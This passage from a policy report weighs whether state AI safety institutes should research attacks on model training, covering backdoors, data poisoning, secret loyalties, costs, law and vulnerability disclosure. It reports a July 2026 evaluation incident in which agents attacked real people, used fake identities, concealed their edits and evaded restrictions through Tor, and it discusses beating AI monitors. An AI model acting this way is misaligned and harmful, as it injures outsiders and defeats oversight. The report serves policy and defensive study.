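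TrojAI's researchers had found something similar, which they call "natural" Trojans. A model can pick up a weakness that nobody planted, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass because the cows in its training pictures always stood on grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit such a weakness as if it had been planted. Detecting one therefore doesn't show whether the model's developer was careless or somebody tampered with the data, which is a serious gap for a government deciding whether to trust a foreign supplier.

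Two other results are discouraging. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do a great deal of work each time they changed domain. The teams could also weaken a backdoor, but no one found a way to be sure it was completely gone.

TrojAI is activity 3 on a large scale. Its researchers planted flaws for years to improve tests of finished models, and the programme deliberately left out most methods for finding poisoned data. A developer could not have learned from it how much poisoned data would get through a filter, or which staff members could tamper with a training run unnoticed.

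The agency that houses CAISSI has long experience comparing detectors on models with known flaws. It is unclear how much of that experience has reached CAISSI.

### Attacks on military systems

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded related work. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) worked on defences against attempts to fool AI systems. A newer programme, SABER, focuses on attack. Through it, DARPA wants to build a model red team that can assess the AI in military equipment under conditions similar to those on a battlefield. SABER's programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that no well-developed capability for this existed.

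According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the agency will form the red team by combining the contractors it selects, and a bidder that knows only about hacking can still compete. The targets include a vehicle with cameras and lidar and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. DARPA will vary how much information the red team gets about its target to see how much difference access makes. Marks and colleagues varied access in much the same way in their auditing exercise.

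DARPA lists data poisoning among the attacks that researchers have confirmed in theory but not demonstrated in operational settings, so SABER might come to include it. But SABER targets systems already in use, which makes it closer to activities 1 and 2 than to attacks on training. SABER also avoids the hardest problem for a civilian institute, which is needing a company's goodwill, because armed forces can attack their own equipment without it.

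### What CAISI tested in Chinese models

As described above, CAISSI's mandate covers possible backdoors in adversaries' systems. Between September 2025 and July 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, published at least five assessments of Chinese models. The first covered three DeepSeek models (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). CAISI then evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and later DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). The last two are *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

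| Published | Model | What the testers measured | One of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political bias, adoption | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Ability, censorship, adoption | It matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
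| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ability, cost | It was about eight months behind the leading US models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Ability, hijacking, safeguards | No publicly available hijacking attack succeeded |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking ability, safeguards | It completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts |

None of these accounts describes a search for backdoors. The hijacking tests check whether a model obeys a malicious instruction that the tester has hidden in an email, a document or a calendar entry. A model that ignores such instructions may still contain a backdoor that someone planted in training.

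The censorship test on Kimi K2 Thinking comes closest, because it revealed a behaviour that depends on the language of the question. CAISI asked the same kind of question in four languages. This method works when the tester can guess what triggers the behaviour, as with the date in *SilentCall*, but not when the trigger is an arbitrary phrase.

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so it could in principle have tried a scanner that examines the model's internals. It published no such scan, and there are reasonable explanations for this. Microsoft's scanner had been tested only on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and a clean result on a much larger model might have given false reassurance. Other agencies may also have looked for backdoors in secret.

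In Congress, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China have since spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. One finding was that the behaviour and security of these models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This applies the previous section's argument to imported models, and is much weaker than a claim that anyone has found a backdoor. The report has a classified annex.

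European Union agencies are also evaluating Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Like CAISI's assessments, these evaluations are activity 1.

### What changed as a result?

TrojAI produced the most public material: its datasets, its leaderboard and many papers. Reese and colleagues say the datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, but admit that they involved outside researchers less than they had hoped. They also recommend that any organisation using AI in critical systems have a dedicated red team or a certification body test its models before use, and that it combine this testing with careful data sourcing and monitoring. It is less clear whether any agency has rejected or repaired a model because of a TrojAI detector.

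*Deep Ignorance* came with its filtering code and a set of trained models, which other researchers can use to study how removing part of the training data affects a model. AISI claims more direct effects in its recruitment notice, saying that the misuse group has found new vulnerabilities and worked with leading companies to fix them. The notice doesn't name the vulnerabilities or say whether any involved training. On data poisoning and fine-tuning interfaces, AISI claims there only to have produced "insights into the feasibility and effectiveness of attacks and defences".

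NIST lists *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* among CAISSI's recent publications. This guidance touches on training, but nothing in the listing connects it to attack research.

The AI Security Institute said it was releasing the 250-document study to raise awareness and to spur others to protect their models. Outsiders can see some evidence of awareness, since Banerjee and Aarne based their estimate of what a data filter has to catch on the 250-document experiment, and their proposals for developers and the US government rest partly on it. Only developers know whether they have tightened their filters in response, because companies rarely explain how their filters work, and doing so could help attackers.

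## Why a government institute rather than companies, universities or contractors?

An institute such as AISI or CAISI needs a reason to attack model training itself, because others could do the work. Developers are the obvious choice, since they own the filters, the data and the machines. University researchers also publish attacks, and a government that wanted more could hire a contractor.

Banerjee and Aarne make the fullest case for state action. But a state can act by paying others or passing a law, without having its own staff poison a model. Most of the arguments below support state funding or state intelligence more than they support a state laboratory. The exception is the argument that an outsider can compare companies.

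### Would companies do enough on their own?

When a company releases a model with a planted flaw, other people suffer much of the harm. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an imagined attack in late 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal the passwords of engineers at a leading AI company, work out how its data filters operate, and poison a coding agent. The agent then writes subtly insecure software for banks, defence contractors and government agencies, and nobody notices for nine months. The company would lose customers, but the banks and agencies would have to replace nine months of software. A company has little reason to count their losses when it sets its security budget.

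Other kinds of security have stronger commercial support than protection against tampering. An outage costs a company revenue at once, so companies work hard to prevent outages. The theft of model weights gets growing attention, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for defending against it. Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent framework for tampering. Many of the protective measures they recommend also slow engineers down, which puts a company at a disadvantage in a race with competitors. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that the market is unlikely to supply the research.

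This argument from incentives is plausible, but they don't estimate what companies spend on the problem or how much would be enough, and they grant that a tampering scandal would hurt a company's reputation. If poison got into pre-training and later training couldn't remove it, the developer might also have to start again, which they call "financially catastrophic". Companies already do some of this research. Anthropic's staff built the sleeper agents and helped run the 250-document study.

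Companies probably underinvest most in finding flaws that harm outsiders without visibly degrading the product. A company has strong reason to catch sabotage that makes its model less capable, but less reason to look for a backdoor that would harm only a foreign ministry.

Even then, the remedy could be a grant or a legal duty on companies to test their own training.

### What governments know about attackers

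Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker, and governments know much more about some of them than others.

Foreign states are the most capable attackers. By RAND's levels, the strongest could assign up to 1,000 people to a top-priority operation for several years, with a budget of nearly $1 billion. A criminal syndicate or well-funded terrorist group might manage ten professionals and $1 million. States hold back mainly because an attack on an American company could bring sanctions or retaliation if someone traced it to them. They also have a limited stock of secret software flaws and may not want to use one up on a minor target.

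A company can't easily find out which foreign intelligence service is interested in it, or how that service recruits employees. American agencies have worked on such questions for decades. But the people who know the answers mostly work in intelligence and law enforcement, not at AISI or CAISI, and they know more about break-ins and recruitment than about poisoned data. A security agency could warn a company about a recruiter without anyone training a model.

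Insiders are the next group. A government can help with those who work for a foreign service, but an employer is more likely to notice those who have a grievance or a cause. The law is also less clear for insiders. Banerjee and Aarne write that the American law on economic espionage plainly applies when a foreign government is involved, but that no court seems to have decided whether the main computer-crime law covers an employee who corrupts a model using access the company gave them.

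Terrorist groups have less money and skill, so they would probably poison public datasets in crude ways. These attacks are easier to catch, and developers can best defend against them by testing their own filters.

The fourth attacker is a misaligned AI system that tampers with the training of its successor. Spies have no special knowledge of this attacker, but staff at the AI Security Institute may. *Control Red Team*, a 2026 recruitment notice from the institute, describes a group that works out how an AI attacker would operate inside a leading developer and then tries to beat the monitors meant to catch it. The institute itself has this expertise, which would carry over fairly naturally to attacks on training.

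### Investigating the people in charge

Senior executives are the insiders a company is least able to police. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the review of their own conduct. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as earlier cases of concentrated power without accountability. An executive who planted a secret loyalty in a model could use that model to sway policy and public debate. A security team that reports to the chief executive can't credibly rule out that the chief executive did this.

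The premise seems right, as far as anyone can judge without a known case. But an outside investigator needs access that the executive doesn't control, and neither institute has it. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits and for independent evaluation of AI development as well as of finished models (ARI 2026). Without a law requiring this, an institute could investigate executives only when invited.

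A government institute could still prepare by planting loyalties in its own models, as Lamerton and Roger did, and studying what traces the tampering leaves in the training records. That would help show which records a company should store where no single executive can alter them.

The states on Banerjee and Aarne's list of attackers are America's adversaries, but a model secretly loyal to an American president would be just as compromised, and CAISSI, as part of the government, would be badly placed to report it. Reuters relayed a report that the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre in spring 2026. ABC News reported that some critics fear the administration could have the centre's findings altered or muted to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

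### Comparing one company with another

Each developer knows its own training pipeline but sees little of its competitors'. An outsider who attacked several developers' pipelines could tell whether a weakness was one firm's mistake or common to the industry.

The control team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) already tests a different defence, monitors, from several developers, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. AISI offers recruits "privileged insight" into how those companies keep their models under control. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers, so AISI could act as an honest broker on highly technical questions.

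A contractor hired by several companies could also compare them, but it would have a reason not to embarrass the developers who pay it, and each client could forbid it to reuse what it learned. AISI depends on companies for access but not for its budget, which is the best argument for a public institute rather than just public funding. This argument assumes that companies would give the institute access to their training, as they have to their monitors, and training methods are among the things they guard most closely.

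### Who would get the work under the fullest plan?

Banerjee and Aarne argue for state action, but they don't assign the experiments to an institute like CAISSI. In the exercises they propose, private security firms such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits would attack the models, and intelligence staff would carry out the network intrusions, because few teams are good at both.

They would give the longer research to agencies modelled on DARPA, where programme managers pay outside teams to work on a hard problem. They want three new programme managers, one each for detecting tampered models, securing the infrastructure, and controlling untrusted models during use. NIST and CAISI, as the centre was then called, would write voluntary security standards.

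They give no reason why CAISI should not do the laboratory work itself. The plan resembles TrojAI, which they regard as a success, but NIST staff were on the team that prepared TrojAI's poisoned models. Even a programme that contracts out most of its research may therefore need some government staff who know how to plant a flaw in a model.

Funding agencies have weaknesses too. Their programmes end, and the people who ran them move on. The agencies are also not automatically independent of the companies. Matt Clifford, the chair of a British funding agency called the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), took a lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep both jobs. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked what would stop commercially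 valuable information from passing between the two organisations. A company asked to show ARIA's contractors how it trains its models might well ask the same thing, particularly if it competes with Anthropic.

### What companies and universities do better

The companies' best reply is that only they have the data, filters and training pipelines used to make their models. An institute can build its own pipeline, but its data and filters will differ from a company's, and poison that survives in one pipeline may fail in the other. The institute also can't measure how well a company's filter works without access to it. An institute working alone can therefore learn how a kind of attack behaves, but not whether a particular company's model is protected against it.

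Universities and independent researchers have a different advantage. There are many of them, and they try odd things. Banerjee and Aarne describe a recent example, the inductive backdoor. The model arrives at both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from other material, so neither has to appear in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting it. They also cite a data-poisoning study of 24 leading models, which found that larger models picked up bad behaviour from a small amount of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did. Discoveries like these depend more on ideas than on official status, and a government institute with a dozen attack researchers is unlikely to have more ideas than the rest of the field.

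Academics advance their careers more by finding a new attack than by repeating an old one for the fourth time on a larger model. People designing filters need those repetitions, because a defence based on one result from one small model may address the wrong problem. A public institute can do this dull work, provided that its managers don't judge it by the standards of a university department.

The performers also need not be rivals, since AISI and Anthropic worked together on the 250-document study.

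### Staff, budgets and the queue

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has over 100 technical staff, but it says its whole Red Team is about a dozen people, who have spent two years breaking companies' safeguards. AISI pays most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has attracted excellent people even though the private sector pays more.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, so AISI gets roughly $80 million (£60 million). In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI's testing, research and technical standards, or $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spread that evenly over three years, AISI's annual budget would rise by about two-thirds.

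The work is also growing. At the end of November, AISI's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, and wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations". The passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) are warnings of this general kind. They include no request for staff, money or powers, and no mention of attacks on training.

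Burnham responded by giving the institute more to do. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries and its independent evaluations to AI companies (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement mentions £500 million from the Budget, but that also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

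Moving AISI staff to attack research would leave fewer people to test unreleased models, and those tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. They also argue that AISI can no longer count on early access to new models and should develop work that doesn't depend on it. Experiments on its own models would fit that advice.

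CAISI has less to work with. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in, ABC News reports. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money. If we guess that an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the present budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

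### What would the experiments cost?

Computing power is less of an obstacle than it first appears. Using the estimate above of six operations per parameter per token, the largest model in the 250-document study took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. A GPU, the kind of chip that developers use for training, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, one GPU would need about 14,000 hours, and 100 would need about six days.

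Rental prices vary with the chip and the contract, so the table uses an illustrative round figure of $3 per GPU-hour. The costs rise or fall in proportion to that price. The 70-billion-parameter model is hypothetical and is assumed to train on 20 tokens per parameter, as in the study. The last row is an example from Banerjee and Aarne, with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens.

| Training run | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
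|---|---|---|---|
| One 13-billion-parameter model | 2.0 × 10²² | 14,000 | $42,000 |
| All 72 models trained from scratch in the 250-document study | 2.5 × 10²³ | 175,000 | $525,000 |
| One 70-billion-parameter model | 5.9 × 10²³ | 408,000 | $1.2 million |
| One frontier model (illustrative) | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 billion | $6.3 billion |

These figures leave out failed runs, storage and staff. The frontier figure is probably too high. At this speed, training would take 100,000 GPUs well over two years, and no developer would wait that long. Newer chips are faster, and many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model used a tenth of them, a run would cost about $630 million. That is still about eight times AISI's annual budget, and one run would show very little because the experimenters would have no clean model to compare it with.

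An institute can afford smaller studies. It could repeat all the from-scratch training in the 250-document study for about half a million dollars, which is about half the yearly cost of five AISI researchers at the top of the pay scale, including pensions. For studies up to at least this size, researchers are scarcer than computing power.

At 20 tokens per parameter, doubling a model's parameters also doubles its training tokens, so the cost of training quadruples. The study trained nine models for each combination of size and amount of text. If AISI spent a tenth of its present budget on computing for one set of nine, it could afford models of about 60 billion parameters. CAISSI could afford about 21 billion with the same share of its budget. Both sizes exceed the original study's 13 billion, and AISI's result would be a useful check on whether the number of documents stays roughly constant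 as models grow. But a 60-billion-parameter model would be less than an eightieth the size of the frontier model in the table.

Starting from a model that someone else has trained is much cheaper. Training an open-weight model of 70 billion parameters on another 100 million tokens takes about 29 GPU-hours by the same estimate, or less than $100. An institute could run hundreds of such experiments on backdoors, secret loyalties and ways of removing both. University groups can afford them too, so the institute would have to justify running them by carefully repeating existing work or by testing for threats that others neglect.

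An institute working alone can therefore study poisoning by training models with tens of billions of parameters from scratch, and can study post-training attacks on considerably larger ones. It can't afford to test whether the pattern holds in pre-training at the frontier. A bigger budget would help with that, but the institute would still need a company's co-operation to find out whether poison would get through that company's filters and survive its post-training.

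## What harm could the research itself cause?

An institute that plants flaws in its own models has to keep those flaws from reaching anyone else. It could fail by having an accident in a test, leaking poisoned data, or breaking the law. Even if nothing goes wrong, the research could alarm a rival state. The evidence is strongest for accidents, because AISI had a serious one in July 2026, although it happened during an ordinary evaluation and not an attack on training.

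### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which seven models made 122 attempts at hacking challenges on two simulated networks. AISI wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with these models, so it gave them open internet access and switched off the filters developers normally use to block hacking.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs.

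In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files to strangers to get them to run malicious code. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used its accounts. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

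The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no system watching the evaluation as it ran. If the agent hadn't used Tor, the activity might have gone on for longer.

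AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It had already told GitHub and helped it remove what the agents had left there, and it planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Publishing the account brought AISI bad publicity. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, told his readers that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies".

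AISI also paused its riskiest hacking tests. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, that it could resume most evaluation work. It had tightened its controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify, and added monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens. It also now designs evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped with these changes.

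AISI gave several explanations for what went wrong. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough. It had also not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

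Such an instruction might not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded, for unsound reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Models from other companies gave similar results.

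### Could an institute contain attack research?

Many experiments on training lack the main hazard of the July incident. The models in the 250-document study, for instance, could only write text, so they could not contact a software maintainer. The danger is greater when researchers plant flaws in agents that use tools. To test a backdoor like the one in *SilentCall*, which uploads data to an attacker, researchers need an imitation network to receive the data. Researchers who let AI agents design the poison or run the experiments would bring back the July hazard even if the poisoned model were harmless.

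AISI's record is mixed. It reacted quickly once it noticed the activity, and it told the public, but it had already described warning signs on its blog. In April it reported that an agent in one of its test environments had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. On 21 July, four days before the activity began, it reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

The companies have done no better at containing their models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into outsiders' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, from January. The company found that case only in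 August, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta had similar incidents that summer. There is little reason to think a company's laboratory would contain attack research more safely than a state institute's.

The American government responded in October with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA is the civilian agency for cybersecurity. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting it. Several would suit attack research well:

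- Let agents reach only approved network addresses, through a gateway that someone monitors.
- Use machines once and then discard them.
- Watch for ways in which an agent could copy a model's weights.
- Assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

Johnson adds that the guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A month later, Australia's cybersecurity agency published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

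The American guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions, but a footnote treats the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed. Suppose an institute plants a backdoor, the model gets internet access by mistake, and the backdoor damages somebody's system. Under the footnote, the backdoor's action would not in itself make this a control incident, even though the institute never meant it to happen. An institute that plants flaws would need a broader definition for its own reporting.

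### Could poisoned data or models leak?

Material from a poisoning experiment could end up in the data that developers collect. The July incident came close. The agents left malicious code and hidden instructions for other AI systems on a public code host, the kind of site Pliny the Liberator had used. AISI and GitHub removed the material, but anyone could have copied it first.

Harmless research data have already leaked into model training by accident. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes early versions of the model that referred to Jones Foods, a chicken company invented for one of Anthropic's own experiments on deception, because public transcripts of the experiment had got into the training data. Anthropic noticed because the name was so odd. A subtler planted behaviour would have been harder to trace.

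A leak is more dangerous the more poisoned documents it contains. The 250-document study put at most 500 into any one model's training data. If all 500 leaked and a developer's filter caught 99% of them, about five would get through, probably too few to matter, since the attack failed even with 100. Experiments on filters need more documents. To measure a filter that catches 99.9% of poison, researchers might use 10,000, which would give them only about ten misses to count. If that set leaked to a developer whose filter caught 97%, about 300 documents would get through. Websites and datasets also copy one another's text, which would make the leak worse.

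An institute can avoid most of the harm this research could cause by keeping the poisoned documents on isolated machines and deleting them when the experiment ends. It can also store a clean dataset and a program that adds the poison during training, so that no finished poisoned dataset exists to be uploaded by accident. Such storage can fail, as the theft of hacking tools from state agencies has shown, but a set of gibberish documents is much less useful to a thief than a working hacking tool.

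Other researchers need some of the material to check the results or test their detectors. An institute can label what it releases, for instance by putting a unique string of characters in every file so that developers can search for it and discard the files. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, did this to keep their questions out of training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) nevertheless disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had got into the model's training set. A label helps only if developers look for it and nobody has removed it.

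Flawed models are harder to label than documents. An institute can put a warning in the model's name and publish the file's digital fingerprint, but neither helps once someone has trained the model further and uploaded it under another name. The best protection is probably to release only models whose planted behaviour would do little damage, such as answering in German. The institute could keep models with dangerous backdoors and run outsiders' detectors on them, as TrojAI's test team did with the models it withheld.

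### What does the law allow?

Breaking into a company's systems to test its training would be a crime for almost anyone at a civilian institute. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids knowingly accessing a computer without authority. It also forbids knowingly unauthorised acts meant to impair a program or the reliability of data, and punishes them with up to ten years in prison. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has similar bans.

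The American act exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and British intelligence agencies and police can obtain warrants to interfere with equipment under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. AISI belongs to a science ministry and CAISI to a standards agency, so neither exception covers them.

A company's consent removes most of the problem, but a company can consent only for what it controls. Its training may run on a cloud provider's machines and use customers' data, and the provider or the customers could object. In the July incident, a test reached people who had never agreed to it. Both laws depend heavily on what a person knew or intended, and AISI's staff did not know that the agents would attack outsiders. A team that repeated the set-up after August would find it harder to claim that it did not know.

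It is less clear whether putting test poison on a public website is illegal. Someone who posts strange text on their own site has not broken into anything, and the developer chose to collect it. A prosecutor could still argue that the person meant to corrupt the developer's data, and no court seems to have settled the question. Posting on someone else's site may also break that site's rules. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions in July broke its terms of service.

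Secretly submitting flawed material to a public project can destroy trust, even if it is legal. In 2021, the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, learned that researchers at the University of Minnesota had submitted deliberately flawed code to see whether reviewers would catch it. The maintainers banned the university from contributing and reviewed its earlier contributions, and the researchers withdrew their paper. A government institute that did this to public datasets could expect a worse reaction, since the volunteers who run them would have reason to wonder what else it had planted.

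Researchers can usually study poisoning without exposing other people to poisoned data. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, studied image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses had expired, so an attacker could buy them and change the pictures. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large datasets. They bought some addresses to count how many people were still downloading from them, but did not serve any poisoned images. An institute could similarly publish harmless marked text to see which passages reach a dataset, and test the poison separately on its own machines.

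### Would rival states see preparation for sabotage?

An institute that learns how to corrupt its own model training also learns much of what it would need to corrupt someone else's. A rival state can't see what the institute intends, so it may prepare for an attack, and its preparations may then alarm the first state. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

The worry is more serious if governments expect to sabotage one another's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one state seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would disable the project, and that fear of this should hold every state back. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The methods they list range from spying to physical attacks on data centres,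 and include using insiders to tamper with training data or weights and hackers to quietly degrade a training run. A government that expects such sabotage could see a state laboratory that is good at poisoning models as part of an arsenal.

Even purely defensive success could alarm rival states. If deterrence depends on each side being able to sabotage the other's training, a state that secures its own training removes its rivals' ability to deter it. Nuclear strategists have long made the same objection to missile defence.

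However, there are good reasons to doubt that this kind of deterrence would work. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states can't see one another's progress well enough, so they could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. The nuclear comparison is also loose, because nuclear states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas here they would threaten to strike first. Poisoning is also a poor threat because it works best when the victim doesn't notice it. A suspicious government could still misread an institute's work, but these problems weaken the claim that securing training would upset a stable balance.

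So far there is little sign that open research provokes anyone. TrojAI, backed by an intelligence research agency, ran in public for years without any publicly known retaliation. University groups in many countries publish similar attacks, so a rival would learn very little from one more paper by AISI. Secret work would be harder to explain, as would replicating a Chinese company's training pipeline without its consent. Replicating a British or American pipeline with the owner's agreement has a much more obvious defensive purpose.

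## What happened when security agencies both fixed and exploited flaws?

An institute that attacks model training will eventually find a weakness that a spy agency could use. It can tell the people who can fix it, or keep quiet so the state can exploit it. Intelligence agencies have faced this choice with software for decades. They look for flaws in the products their targets use, but hospitals and banks at home usually have the same flaws, because much of the world runs the same few products.

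### The American procedure

Since 2010 the US government has decided such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An "equity" is an agency's interest in repairing or using a flaw. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017. According to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017), technology experts had been demanding more openness, especially after a 2016 leak of NSA hacking tools.

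The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out these steps:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, not yet publicly known, submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. It describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object.
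3. If an agency objects, specialists from both sides have seven business days to settle the matter. If they can't, it goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and votes when its members disagree.
4. An agency that disputes the result can take the case up to the National Security Council.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the submitting agency tells the product's maker, within seven business days where possible. If the board chooses secrecy, it reviews the case every year until the flaw is public or repaired.

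Ten departments and agencies sit on the board. Some, such as the CIA and the Defense Department (which includes the NSA), have obvious uses for a secret flaw. Others, such as Treasury and Energy, have more reason to worry about banks and power stations. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, also has a seat.

Board members consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh this against the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations, and consider how companies and allies would react if they learned that the government had known about it. The board's default is to disclose the flaw unless the government has an "overriding interest" in using it. The board can also choose a middle option, such as publishing advice that reduces the risk without revealing the flaw.

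Some flaws never reach a vote. If an agency has promised a partner secrecy, or needs the flaw for a sensitive operation, it reports the flaw only to the board's chair, under rules in a classified annex. Contracts can also keep a flaw out of review. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a dead gunman's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. The charter also excludes from review products designed without any security and the misuse of a product's ordinary features.

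The secretariat writes an annual report with an unclassified summary. Since 2019 Congress has also required the intelligence agencies to publish how many flaws the government disclosed.

### GCHQ's version

In November 2018, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own procedure for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it finds. In the announcement, the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, said that the agency does not disclose them all. Each flaw goes first to a panel of technical experts, then to an Equity Board, and finally to the NCSC's chief executive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. The default is again disclosure. In ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, gave two grounds for an exception: an overriding intelligence case, or a risk that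 disclosure would make the product's users less secure.

Levy's second ground matters for AI. If nobody can repair a flaw, disclosing it mainly helps attackers. For a similar reason, GCHQ exempts flaws in products their makers no longer support.

The British board has fewer civilians than the American one and more outside supervision. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, complained in its response, *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, that nearly all the decision-makers seemed to come from the intelligence community. Other departments join the Equity Board "as required", and GCHQ does not specify which. However, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how the process works in practice, as IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* confirms, and the American charter has no equivalent role.

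### What does "over 90 percent" mean?

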